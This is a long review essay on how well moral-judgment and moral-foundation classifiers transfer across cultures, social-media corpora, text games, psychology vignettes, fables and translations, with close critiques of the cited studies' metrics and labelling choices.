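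In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) warn against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intent. They cite a survey of ethnographic records by Curtin and colleagues, who found strict liability, meaning the same penalty whether or not the harm was intended, in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. These rules mostly concerned homicide and often served to compensate the victim's family. A society with such rules could still consider motive closely in other matters, as Los Angeles does even though speeding there is an offence whatever the driver intended.

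Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. But the same people readily separate accident from intention when someone kills a neighbour's chicken.

Barrett and Saxe also point out that the ten societies in the data differed more over how bad each offence was than over how much intent mattered. Their reading explains the evidence better than a simple divide between cultures that care about intent and cultures that don't, but it doesn't make transfer any easier. A classifier trained on American labels would probably learn that taking a stranger's bag by mistake is not wrong. To predict judgments elsewhere, it would have to learn which mistakes excuse which offences in each place.

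### Purity, authority and duty

There is less evidence on purity. In the ten-society study, Barrett and colleagues found the least disagreement about intent in the food-taboo story. They had reason to expect the most disagreement there, because earlier Western research had found that intent matters least for purity violations. But one story about food can't represent all the rules about sex, religion and the body.

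People who defer to authority in the same way can still judge an act differently if their local authorities disagree about it. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people generally judged a wrong less severely if local authorities approved of it, or if it happened far away or long ago.

Duties to family show a similar pattern. Curry and colleagues found that helping kin counts as good wherever they had evidence about it, and their examples include avenging a dead relative. They cite a 1992 survey by Ericksen and Horton, which found that vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral imperative in 38. Curry and colleagues didn't measure how societies rank their values, but their impression was that some put revenge first and others put group unity first.

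People may also agree on a verdict but justify it differently. According to the review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, people in collectivist cultures appeal more often to convention, while people in individualist cultures rely more on abstract principles. A classifier that outputs only a verdict, such as "wrong", would not capture this difference.

### Severity and contested cases

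People in different societies can also agree on how severe an offence is, if it is serious enough. Curry and colleagues summarize a 1976 survey by Graeme Newman in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on which antisocial acts to tolerate, how much official punishment each deserved, and how the acts ranked. The ten-society study found much more variation in severity, but it included small communities without the courts and criminal codes that all six of Newman's countries have.

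Even within one community, agreement on contested cases is low. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) selected 135 dilemmas from the AITA forum for *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, deliberately including many controversial ones. The verdicts ranged from near consensus to almost even splits. If a share *p* of a community holds one of two views, two randomly chosen members agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 90.5% when opinion is split 95 to 5, but 52% when it is split 60 to 40.

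People's judgments on contested cases can also shift when they see how others voted. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 people for a verdict, showed some of them how forum users had voted, and then asked again. Those who saw the votes, without any arguments, changed their verdict or lost confidence 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Labels for these cases may therefore depend partly on whether annotators could see others' verdicts.

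Readers within a country also disagree about cases like these, so low agreement between two countries is not by itself evidence of a cultural difference. If 60% of Indian readers blame the narrator, a classifier that correctly predicts the Indian majority's judgment will match only 60% of individual Indian judgments.

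## Do detectors of moral language transfer between tweets, forums and news?

Moral foundation classifiers should transfer more easily than classifiers that judge conduct, because they only identify the moral concern a text expresses. Researchers have also tested their transfer more systematically, mostly on English tweets, forum comments and news articles. The classifiers usually do worse on a new source, but estimates of how much worse vary widely. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers labelled the texts and scored the models.

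### Two corpora with different labels

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues published in 2020, contains about 35,000 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. Trained annotators gave each tweet one or more of ten moral labels or marked it non-moral. Virtues and vices have separate labels, such as "care" and "harm".

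Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, built a counterpart from 16,123 Reddit comments on US politics, French politics and everyday life. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment. The virtue and vice of each foundation share one label, so a comment condemning abuse is labelled care. The corpus also splits fairness into equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit), and adds "thin morality" for moral judgments that fit no foundation.

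### Training on one and testing on the other

In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, separately on Twitter and Reddit data, then tested each model on both. They used four moral foundations, leaving out sanctity, and a non-moral label. Their main score was micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing F1. DistilBERT trained on Twitter scored 0.772 on tweets but 0.623 on Reddit. When trained on Reddit, it scored 0.687 on Reddit and 0.672 on tweets. They conclude that Reddit training transfers better, because the score drops only 1.5 points from Reddit to Twitter, compared with 14.9 points from Twitter to Reddit.

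But this compares each model with its own score on the platform it was trained on, and tweets were easier to classify. The Twitter-trained model scored 6.4 points below the Reddit-trained one on Reddit, while the Reddit-trained model scored 10.0 points below the Twitter-trained one on Twitter. By this measure, the loss is larger when moving from Reddit to Twitter, which reverses the earlier result.

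Most of the texts are non-moral, so micro-F1 also obscures performance on each foundation. The table shows precision and recall, in percent, for BERT in this study and in a similar test by Trager and colleagues.

| Foundation | Naranbat and colleagues, Reddit to Twitter | Naranbat and colleagues, Twitter to Reddit | Trager and colleagues, Reddit to Twitter | Trager and colleagues, Twitter to Reddit |
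|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 44 / 23 | 46 / 1 | 53 / 30 | 23 / 44 |
| Care | 46 / 45 | 77 / 4 | 58 / 48 | 53 / 35 |
| Fairness | 43 / 30 | 54 / 6 | 76 / 23 | 36 / 32 |
| Loyalty | 60 / 28 | 45 / 3 | 50 / 31 | 48 / 23 |

In the 2025 study, the Twitter-trained model found only 4% of the care comments on Reddit and 1% of the authority comments, while a model trained on Reddit found 56% and 37%. The Twitter-trained model still had a respectable micro-F1 because it labelled nearly everything non-moral, and most comments are non-moral. It was right 77% of the time when it labelled a comment as care.

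Naranbat and colleagues suggest that models learn more general cues from Reddit comments than from tweets because the comments are longer and more varied. This may be part of the explanation, but Trager and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same two corpora and found far higher recall.

A mismatch between the two corpora's labels is a better explanation. Naranbat and colleagues say they kept only the labels whose names appear in both corpora and excluded texts with any others. That would have removed the tweets labelled harm, cheating, betrayal or subversion. A model trained on the remaining tweets would learn to apply "care" to compassion and protection, but the Reddit corpus also uses that label for comments about cruelty. The model would miss most of those comments but still recognize compassion, which fits the low recall and high precision. Trager and colleagues report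 one score per foundation on Twitter, so they presumably merged each foundation's virtue and vice labels.

The two teams also handled rare labels differently. Trager and colleagues cut the Twitter corpus to the same number of examples per label as the Reddit corpus and penalized errors on rare labels more heavily during training. Naranbat and colleagues chose to keep the natural imbalance. A model trained mostly on non-moral texts tends to give every foundation a low probability when the writing is unfamiliar, so few of those probabilities reach 0.5.

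Naranbat and colleagues also propose a new measure, Moral Fairness Consistency. For each foundation, it is 1 minus the difference between the rates at which the two transferred models flag it. They report that loyalty is the most consistent foundation and authority the least. That ranking is doubtful, partly because their recall figures conflict with another measure they report, the "equalized odds difference", which is the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in false-positive rate. For care, BERT's recall was 45% in one direction and 4% in the other, so the equalized odds difference must be at least 0.41, but they give 0.24. The published values fit the recall figures if the rows are mislabelled and the value for authority belongs to the non-moral label. Even with the rows corrected, two models that never flagged authority would get a perfect consistency score for it.

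### Why Mformer looks so much better

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Mformer is a set of five RoBERTa classifiers, one per foundation. They trained it on 87,135 texts from the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and a collection of news articles that Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021. They then tested it on four other datasets without further training:

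- On 115 vignettes, which psychologists had written to violate one foundation each, AUROC was 0.95 for authority and 0.75 for loyalty.
- On 320 arguments from online debates, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.
- On about 29,000 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.80.
- On about 11,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote in response to chatbot answers, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.75.

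These results are compatible with the poor recall on Reddit, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks texts, while recall also depends on the threshold for flagging them. On Mformer's own test set, when Nguyen and colleagues flagged the 5% of texts with the highest care scores, precision was 98% and recall 14%. When they flagged the top half, precision fell to 58% and recall rose to 83%. The Twitter-trained BERT may therefore have ranked Reddit comments reasonably well but flagged too few of them. Naranbat and colleagues don't report the AUROC needed to check this.

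Studies also differ in what they count as a positive example. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if a single annotator had marked it, because they thought annotators were more likely to overlook a foundation than to imagine one. By this rule, 26.5% of Reddit comments express care. Trager and colleagues required at least half of the annotators to mark it, which gives 12.6%. A classifier that catches half of all care comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others would have a precision of 64% if 26.5% of comments express care, but 42% if 12.6% do. Its F1 would fall from 0.56 to 0.46.

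The training mix probably helped too. Mformer was trained on tweets, forum comments and news, so its results don't show how well a model trained on only one of them would have done. The test sets were also a weaker test of transfer than they seem, because the vignettes express one foundation as clearly as possible, and Social Chemistry and the Reddit corpus both draw on the AITA forum. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on rules of thumb partly to missing labels. For example, Mformer gave a high care score to a rule about tempering honesty with compassion, which the crowdworkers had not labelled care. That looks like the crowdworkers' mistake, but one case doesn't show how many of the other errors are also theirs.

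### Training a model to forget the source

Domain-adversarial training tries to improve transfer by removing signs of where a text came from. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, applied it to four datasets: the Twitter corpus, tweets about Covid-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and Hopp's news articles. The method works as follows:

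1. BERT converts each text into a vector.
2. A moral classifier predicts the foundations from the vector. Training adjusts both the classifier and BERT to reduce its errors.
3. A second classifier, the adversary, uses the same vector to guess which dataset the text came from, and training makes it better at guessing.
4. When the adversary's error signal reaches BERT, the program reverses its sign. BERT therefore changes in the direction that makes the source harder to guess.
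5. Unlabelled texts from the target dataset pass through BERT and the adversary only. BERT learns to give them vectors similar to those of the training texts, without seeing their moral labels.

BERT could also fool the adversary by erasing almost everything, including the moral content. Guo and colleagues therefore penalize vectors that drift too far from BERT's original ones. The quantity that BERT's training minimizes is

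*L* = *L*(moral) + λ₁*L*(reconstruction) + λ₂*L*(transformation) − λ₃*L*(source).

The first term is the error in predicting foundations. The next two penalize lost information. The last is the adversary's error, which has a minus sign because BERT is trained to increase it. The λ values set the balance between the terms. The adversary stays off for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data so that BERT can learn the moral labels first.

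As a second remedy for rare labels, Guo and colleagues multiplied the penalty for missing a label by the ratio of texts without it to texts with it. If 5% of texts express loyalty, the penalty for missing that label becomes 19 times as large.

The full model beat plain BERT in all 28 combinations of training and test data, raising the average F1 from 0.28 to 0.37. With the adversary but without the weighting, the average was 0.31, so adding the weighting to the adversary accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Guo and colleagues didn't test the weighting alone, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, how often a model flags each foundation seems to matter at least as much as differences in writing.

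Some of the improvement in F1 is also less useful than it seems. In one test, a model was trained on Covid-19 tweets and tested on 370 tweets from Congress, 36 of which expressed authority. The weighting raised recall for authority from 19% to 97%, but precision was only 12%, so the model must have flagged about 290 tweets. Its precision was barely better than the 10% it would have had by flagging every tweet.

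A method that needs no labelled training data did surprisingly well. It compares a text's average word vector with that of a word list for each moral foundation. On the Twitter corpus it scored 0.38, higher than the full adversarial model did with four of the seven combinations of training datasets. The adversarial model scored higher when its training data included the Congress tweets and at least one other dataset. On news, no model scored above 0.21. The labels may be part of the reason, because even Mformer, which was trained on the news data, reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.75 there.

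### Prompting without training

Prompting a language model, unlike fine-tuning it, doesn't train it on one corpus's labelling habits. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 datasets to compare prompting with fine-tuning. Three are psychological questionnaires and the rest are texts, including tweets, arguments and ethnographies. The labels come from four theories: Moral Foundations Theory, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a list of ten common moral rules, and morality-as-cooperation.

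Chen and colleagues' main finding about prompts is that models do better when they label all the foundations in one reply. On the Reddit corpus, this raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25 over asking about each foundation separately. To find out why, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about one foundation at a time but told it what it had predicted for the other four. The other labels evidently helped, as F1 rose from 0.17 to about 0.47 for authority and from 0.35 to 0.58 for care. One plausible reason is that a model asked only about authority accepts any mention of a boss or a law, while one given the alternatives can choose the closest fit. Adding definitions or examples did not significantly improve results on the foundation datasets, and asking for reasons made them worse.

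The fine-tuned Mformer did better than prompted GPT-4o-mini on held-out tweets, news and Reddit comments, but usually did worse on new kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini beat it on all five foundations for the vignettes and both sets of rules of thumb, though Mformer was slightly ahead on loyalty and sanctity in the debate arguments. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of the texts used to train Mformer. Across four new datasets and five foundations, the untuned model did best in 12 of 20 comparisons. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 texts often made transfer worse, especially for sanctity and loyalty.

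This suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model how a particular group of annotators applied the labels, which helps performance on texts that group labeled and can hurt it on others. But as with ETHICS, the prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, may have been trained on some of the test items, because the vignettes and rules of thumb were public before its release.

### Passages from 60 societies

The test furthest from social media uses 2,436 ethnographic paragraphs about 60 societies, which three coders had labelled for the seven kinds of cooperation in the morality-as-cooperation theory. Chen and colleagues compared their GPT-4o-mini prompt with a dictionary that counts words associated with each kind. The model did about as well as the dictionary, with or without definitions in the prompt. For reciprocity, the model's AUROC was 0.85 and the dictionary's was 0.81, but for family the dictionary scored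 0.89 and the model scored 0.85 or less. For group loyalty and deference, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.79.

The highest figure, 0.96 for fairness with definitions, is based on only seven positive passages. Because most labels were rare, Chen and colleagues flagged the top-scoring 5% of passages for each label, or about 122. At most seven of these could be correct for fairness, so even a perfect ranking would have given a precision of about 6% and an F1 of about 0.11.

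The societies in this test vary far more than the writing does. Every passage is an English account written for outside readers, and two of the three coders also wrote the study that produced the labels. The test therefore shows that a model can detect kinship duties or bravery in scholars' descriptions of many societies, but not that it would detect the same concerns in what members of those societies say themselves. The labels are also uncertain. For example, the model assigned the family label to a passage praising the marital fidelity of the "Laplanders", an old name for the Sámi, but the coders did not.

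### What else differs between the corpora

Comparisons between Twitter, Reddit and news are usually described as tests of genre or platform, but much else changes along with the platform.

| | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus | News corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2017 | 2020–2021, with French politics from 2017 | 2012–2017 |
| Main subjects | Protests, a US election, a hurricane, hate speech | US and French politics, everyday life | Mostly politics |
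| Annotators | Trained undergraduates | Trained undergraduates | Hundreds of crowdworkers |
| Task | Label the whole tweet | Label the whole comment | Highlight passages that express one assigned foundation |
| Label scheme | Separate virtues and vices | Virtue and vice combined, fairness split in two | Five foundations |

The difference in task could matter a great deal. A news annotator knew in advance which foundation to look for and could highlight several sentences at once. Nguyen and colleagues then split the articles into sentences and counted a foundation as present in any sentence that its highlight touched, so a sentence could receive a label because of its neighbour's content.

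Moral language was rare on Reddit, so Trager and colleagues scored comments by their similarity to lists of moral words and drew half of each subject group from the top 5%. The corpus therefore probably contains more of the vocabulary the researchers expected than ordinary Reddit does. The annotators were mostly liberal undergraduates at one private university, and on most labels their agreement beyond chance was low. They had been told not to suppress their own beliefs to reach agreement. A model can't be expected to match labels from another group much better than the annotators matched each other.

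The Twitter and Reddit corpora are unusually similar in some ways. Morteza Dehghani co-authored both, and both relied on undergraduates trained in the same theory. Transfer between corpora from unrelated research groups could be harder.

A cleaner test would have the same people label tweets and forum comments on the same subject from the same year. The closest available comparison is within Reddit, where the platform, annotators and label scheme are constant. Trager and colleagues evaluated BERT separately on each subject and found an F1 for care of 0.72 in everyday life and 0.43 in French politics. Care was over four times as common in the everyday comments, which could explain much of that gap. Authority gives a better comparison because about 8% of comments expressed it in both US and French politics. BERT's F1 for authority was 0.51 in US politics and 0.20 in French politics, although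 the second figure varied considerably between test runs. The French comments also came from different forums and from 2017 instead of 2020, so the difference in subject may not explain the whole gap.

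## Do verdicts carry over from short scenarios to games and stories?

Nearly all tweets, forum comments and news articles discuss real events. Games and stories are further from the sentences on which most moral judgment classifiers were trained. A player's command may be two words long, and a fable may never describe anyone's conduct as wrong. Few studies have directly tested whether verdicts carry over to such text, and the most informative one dates from 2021.

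### An ETHICS classifier in text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on ETHICS to restrain an agent in 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open door", and reads what happens. Players earn points for solving puzzles, whether or not the solution is moral. In expert players' walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

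To measure behaviour, a team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally relevant event. Harm to others is scored from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and killing a person at 3. An agent's immorality score is its total for one episode of up to 100 actions, averaged over all the games and five starting points in each.

The agent chooses its commands in three steps:

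1. GPT-2, a small language model, proposes commands that fit the scene.
2. A second network estimates *Q*(*c*, *a*), the future game points to expect from command *a* in context *c*.
3. The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e^*Q*, so promising commands are more likely.

The moral classifier, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on ETHICS commonsense, acts through a penalty on the second step:

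*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − γ · **1**[*f*(*a*) > τ].

Here *f*(*a*) is the classifier's score for how immoral the command is. The term **1**[...] equals 1 if that score exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes a flagged command e^10 (about 22,000) times less likely than an equally promising unflagged one.

| Source of the penalty | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
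|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Model trained on ETHICS utilitarianism (how pleasant a situation is) | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Model trained on ETHICS commonsense | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels from the game | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is a 39% reduction. Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% in their text, which is roughly the fall divided by 1.90 instead of 3.13. They also write that immorality fell in 23 games, but their table shows 22. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the total fall. Without them, the reduction would be about 26%.

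The classifier therefore achieved about 41% of the improvement that perfect labels made possible, with almost no drop in points, so its verdicts partly carried over to the games. This result covers only a small part of each game, because the agents earned less than 4% of the available points and rarely got far from where they started.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the classifier without the agent. They generated 100 commands at each step of the walkthroughs and checked whether the immoral ones received higher scores. AUROC was 72.5% for the commonsense model and 59.4% for the utilitarianism model. They then chose the threshold τ so that the classifier would flag 10% of the harmless commands. This choice required labels from the games, although training the classifier did not.

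### Commands without context

One reason the transfer was only partial is that the moral score *f*(*a*) in the formula depends only on the command, while the estimate of game points also depends on the context. The classifier received only "I" followed by the command, as in "I take sack," so even a better-trained classifier would have to guess whether taking the sack was theft. An ETHICS scenario usually contains the detail that makes an act wrong, such as who owns an object. In a game, that detail is in the description of the room, and the consequences appear only after the command.

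The game labels also follow a different standard. ETHICS labels only clear wrongdoing as immoral, but the game annotators marked anything with a bad aspect, even if it could be justified. Breaking into a house, for example, counts as immoral whatever the reason.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked these labels in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* by showing crowdworkers 210 marked moments from the games, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers saw a moral issue in 81% of them. They agreed with the original label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. A classifier that judged every action as these workers did would therefore get a mediocre score against the games' labels.

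Ammanabrolu and colleagues then built an agent that takes some context into account. Delphi rated example commands together with the two most recent passages of game text, and a smaller model learned from those examples to propose commands. Commands that Delphi rated as more likely to be bad had less weight in training. The resulting agent behaved harmfully 25% less often than strong existing methods. Context may explain part of this improvement, but Delphi was also a much larger model with more moral training data, and the agent was restrained by a different method.

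Classifiers do much better on games when they are trained on games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games in which players choose from a list of actions. Classifiers trained on some of the games learned to recognize killing, stealing, deception and other attributes from the scene and the chosen action. On games held out from training, accuracy averaged 88.8% and recall 89.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUROC above, and they are compatible with many false alarms. If 5% of actions involved stealing, for example, a classifier with this accuracy and recall would have a precision of only about 30%. Still, the results suggest that classifiers handle new plots more easily than a new kind of text with a new labelling scheme.

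### Psychology vignettes

The short vignettes that psychologists write for experiments look much like ETHICS scenarios, so they should be an easier test than games. An early study, *Contextualized moral inference* (Xie, Hirst and Xu, 2020), used three sets of vignettes, but trained and tested each model on the same set. The models also named the moral category, such as loyalty or fairness, rather than giving a verdict. The best accuracy was 52% on the set with ten categories, and 66% and 49% on the two sets with five.

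A model could reach some of that accuracy from the main verb alone. On the 69 vignettes in the last set, which describe short video clips, a model given only the verb scored 48%, almost as high as the best model given the whole sentence. The verb was much less informative in the ten-category set, where the same approach scored 34%.

Prompted language models at first seemed to judge short scenarios much as people do. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 of those scenarios and added versions with small edits that changed their meaning. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely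 unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, edited wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur (Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on psychology experiments) | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People gave an average rating of −2.9 to a scenario in which someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". When "shame" was changed to "shave", their average rose to +0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. The model also gave almost the same high rating to a campaign to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners and one to release wrongfully convicted prisoners.

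The original correlations were less impressive than they looked. People's average ratings of the 30 original scenarios were all clearly positive or clearly negative, and most were near +3 or −3. A rater who gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would have reached a correlation of 0.99 without distinguishing degrees of wrongness. After the edits, many ratings were close to zero, so a high correlation required finer judgment.

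Some of the edits are also bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife from "interacting with aliens", and it isn't obvious how to rate them. But the strangeness of these edits can't explain the mistake about the prisoners. All four models are now old, and newer ones may rate such sentences more accurately.

The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting predicted people's judgments better than ordinary prompting on MoralExceptQA, a 2022 set of unusual cases in which someone might break a rule. It also cites evidence that models' preferences in moral dilemmas are more extreme than people's, which fits GPT-4o-mini's tendency to rate almost everything close to +4 or −4.

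Models can also reach the same verdict as people while reading the situation differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares people and five models on vignettes about whistleblowing. The models judged the conduct much as people did but attributed different motives to the person in the story. The correlations come from only four versions of the story, and the one for prosocial motives is too imprecise to rely on.

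Questionnaires also differ from scenarios, because they ask about general principles. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi agreed with all the statements researchers gave it from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and rejected almost all of their direct negations. These answers were consistent, but they didn't show which foundations mattered most to Delphi's verdicts. The researchers had to use milder opposing statements to find any differences.

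### From AITA to other forums

In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) trained a classifier, Judge-BERT, on 1.26 million comments from AITA and applied it to ten other Reddit forums, including ones for relationship advice, confessions and casual conversation. Judge-BERT was right on 89.0% of held-out AITA comments. Always choosing the more common answer, that the poster was not at fault, would have been right on 64%.

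Judge-BERT, however, only detects whether a comment blames the poster, which is much easier than judging the poster's conduct. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, 2022), which used similar data, BERT identified the verdict in a comment with 86% accuracy, but the best accuracy for predicting the forum's verdict from the original post was 62%.

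The other forums have no verdict labels, so the 89.0% applies only to AITA. Botzer and colleagues chose forums similar to AITA to limit errors, but acknowledge that they could not verify whether the classifier generalizes. Judge-BERT has only two outputs, so it must give a moral verdict even when a comment contains none. On the casual conversation forum, where most posts are about harmless topics, it labelled many posts as positive although they raised no moral question.

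This uncertainty affects findings based on Judge-BERT's labels. On one relationship forum, it classified 35% of the top comments on men's posts as negative, compared with 27% for women's. Commenters may have blamed men more often. But if the classifier mistakes blunt advice for blame more often than it does other advice, and men receive more blunt advice, part of the gap would come from its errors. A few hundred hand-labelled comments from each forum could have shown whether it did.

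### What a fable's moral can test

Fables seem a natural next step, since each comes with a moral lesson. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition and many attributed to Aesop. A model reads a fable and chooses its moral from five options. Some of the wrong options are morals from other fables, sometimes with adjectives added to fit this one. GPT-4o wrote the others, one based only on the characters' traits and one based only on the story's opening.

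Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct moral 84.8% of the time, GPT-4o 84.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 73.6%. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 28.4%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The most common mistake was choosing the moral based on the story's opening, which suggests that the models gave the opening too much weight.

However, choosing a fable's moral is a different task from judging an act. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay the promised reward. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." Choosing it doesn't require a verdict on the wolf's broken promise. A model could classify the wolf's act as wrong and still choose the wrong moral, or choose the right one only because it is a familiar proverb. The scores are therefore evidence about story interpretation, and only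 indirectly about moral judgment.

Because the models had probably seen many of the fables in training, Marcuzzo and colleagues also altered them. Replacing the characters with similar ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.2%. The largest effect came from adding empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" to the beginning and end, and including a matching moral such as "Accept things as they are" among the options. With every alteration combined, accuracy fell to 71.7%. GPT-4o chose one of the added morals for about 11% of the fables, so it evidently based some answers on the irrelevant sentences rather than the plot.

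Another version of the test replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this option only 30.1% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.3%. Marcuzzo and colleagues compared each model's wrong choices with its answers when it had to label each moral true or false separately. They report that the best models contradicted themselves in roughly 20% of these wrong choices. The rate was 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 18% for DeepSeek R1 and 21% for GPT-4o, but 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top scorer on the main test. For GPT-4o, that is about 15% of all fables.

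In a preliminary test described in their appendix, Marcuzzo and colleagues had five models choose between a fable's original moral and its opposite, written by GPT-4o. The models scored between 92.7% and 97.6%. In a partial-input baseline, where they saw the two morals but no fable, they still scored between 89.8% and 94.2%. The models barely needed the story, because a model can tell that "Honesty is the best policy" is a likelier moral than "Dishonesty is the best policy". The researchers therefore left opposite morals out of the main benchmark. The result doesn't show how well models would do on the five-option test without the fables.

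The collection has also been partly modernized. Five native English speakers with graduate-level education checked the options, and the researchers replaced at least one option for 152 of the fables. Where a moral reflected outdated values, they substituted an updated one that fitted the story. This made the questions fairer to present-day readers, but it removed some cases where the original author and a modern reader would draw different lessons. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover the morality of the past.

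### Fiction and longer narratives

Longer fiction would be a harder test, because a reader may need several chapters to learn why a character lied. Recent work with narratives has mostly measured things other than verdicts. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) argues for testing models with literary fiction because a model can answer an invented scenario by recognizing its type and applying the usual rule. Its scoring rewards attention to context, specific reasoning and a willingness to leave a dilemma unresolved. Those are reasonable signs of careful moral thought, but a model could show all of them and still reach verdicts that most readers reject.

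*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) exposes models to negative narratives and then tests them on standard moral benchmarks. This measures whether a story can change a model's later verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the model judges the characters as readers do.

A direct test would collect verdicts from readers and models on the same characters' actions after the same chapters. It would also have to separate the conduct from the way the narrator presents it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling personal conflicts from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts from four models, so a model that disagrees with readers about a novel may be responding to the narration more than to the act.

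## Does translating a scenario change the verdict?

Retelling a conflict from another person's point of view can change a model's verdict, and translating it might do the same. Researchers often translate English benchmarks because few moral datasets exist in other languages. A score can drop after translation because the translation lost some of the meaning, because the model changed its verdict, or because the original label is wrong for speakers of the new language.

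Suppose a researcher translates a set of English scenarios into Hindi but keeps the original labels, and Hindi speakers disagree with 10% of those labels. A model that predicted Hindi speakers' judgments perfectly would score 90%, while a model that repeated the English labels would score 100%.

### Moral language in Polish translation

In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) tested how much meaning survives translation, using about 50,000 posts from the Moral Foundations Twitter and Reddit corpora. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the posts into Polish, with instructions to keep the tone, slang and profanity. LaBSE, a language model, then converted each post and its translation into vectors that could be compared. The mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.89, where vectors pointing in the same direction score 1 and unrelated sentences score about 0.30.

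A high average could still hide the loss of moral cues, so Skórski also trained simple classifiers to detect each foundation, some on the English vectors and some on the Polish ones. Across each full corpus, AUROC was 0.001 to 0.019 lower in Polish. In tests on single topics, the median gap was 0.018 and the largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter.

The Polish translations kept the labels that English-speaking annotators had given the original posts, and no Polish speaker judged the translations. The result shows that a classifier can recover those annotators' labels from Polish text. It doesn't show whether Poles would find the same moral concerns in the posts, let alone whether they would condemn the same conduct.

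This also undermines Skórski's claim that authority had the largest gap in both corpora because Polish discourse expresses authority differently. The Polish data are all translations of English posts. More likely, the translations lost some cues, or LaBSE represents those cues less well in Polish.

Translation is also less likely to change a post's moral foundation label than its verdict. In one post, the writer asked whether it was wrong to have been "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple, and the Polish translation used a much coarser verb. The post still concerns loyalty and betrayal, but a reader of the translation might judge the writer more harshly.

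Similarity scores can't reliably detect problems like this. Changing "shame" to "shave" in the story about the elder's beard reversed people's judgment, though most of the sentence stayed the same. Good translations can also score too low. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of "frenemy" and a natural Chinese equivalent, "plastic sister", which scored only 0.43 on a similar measure.

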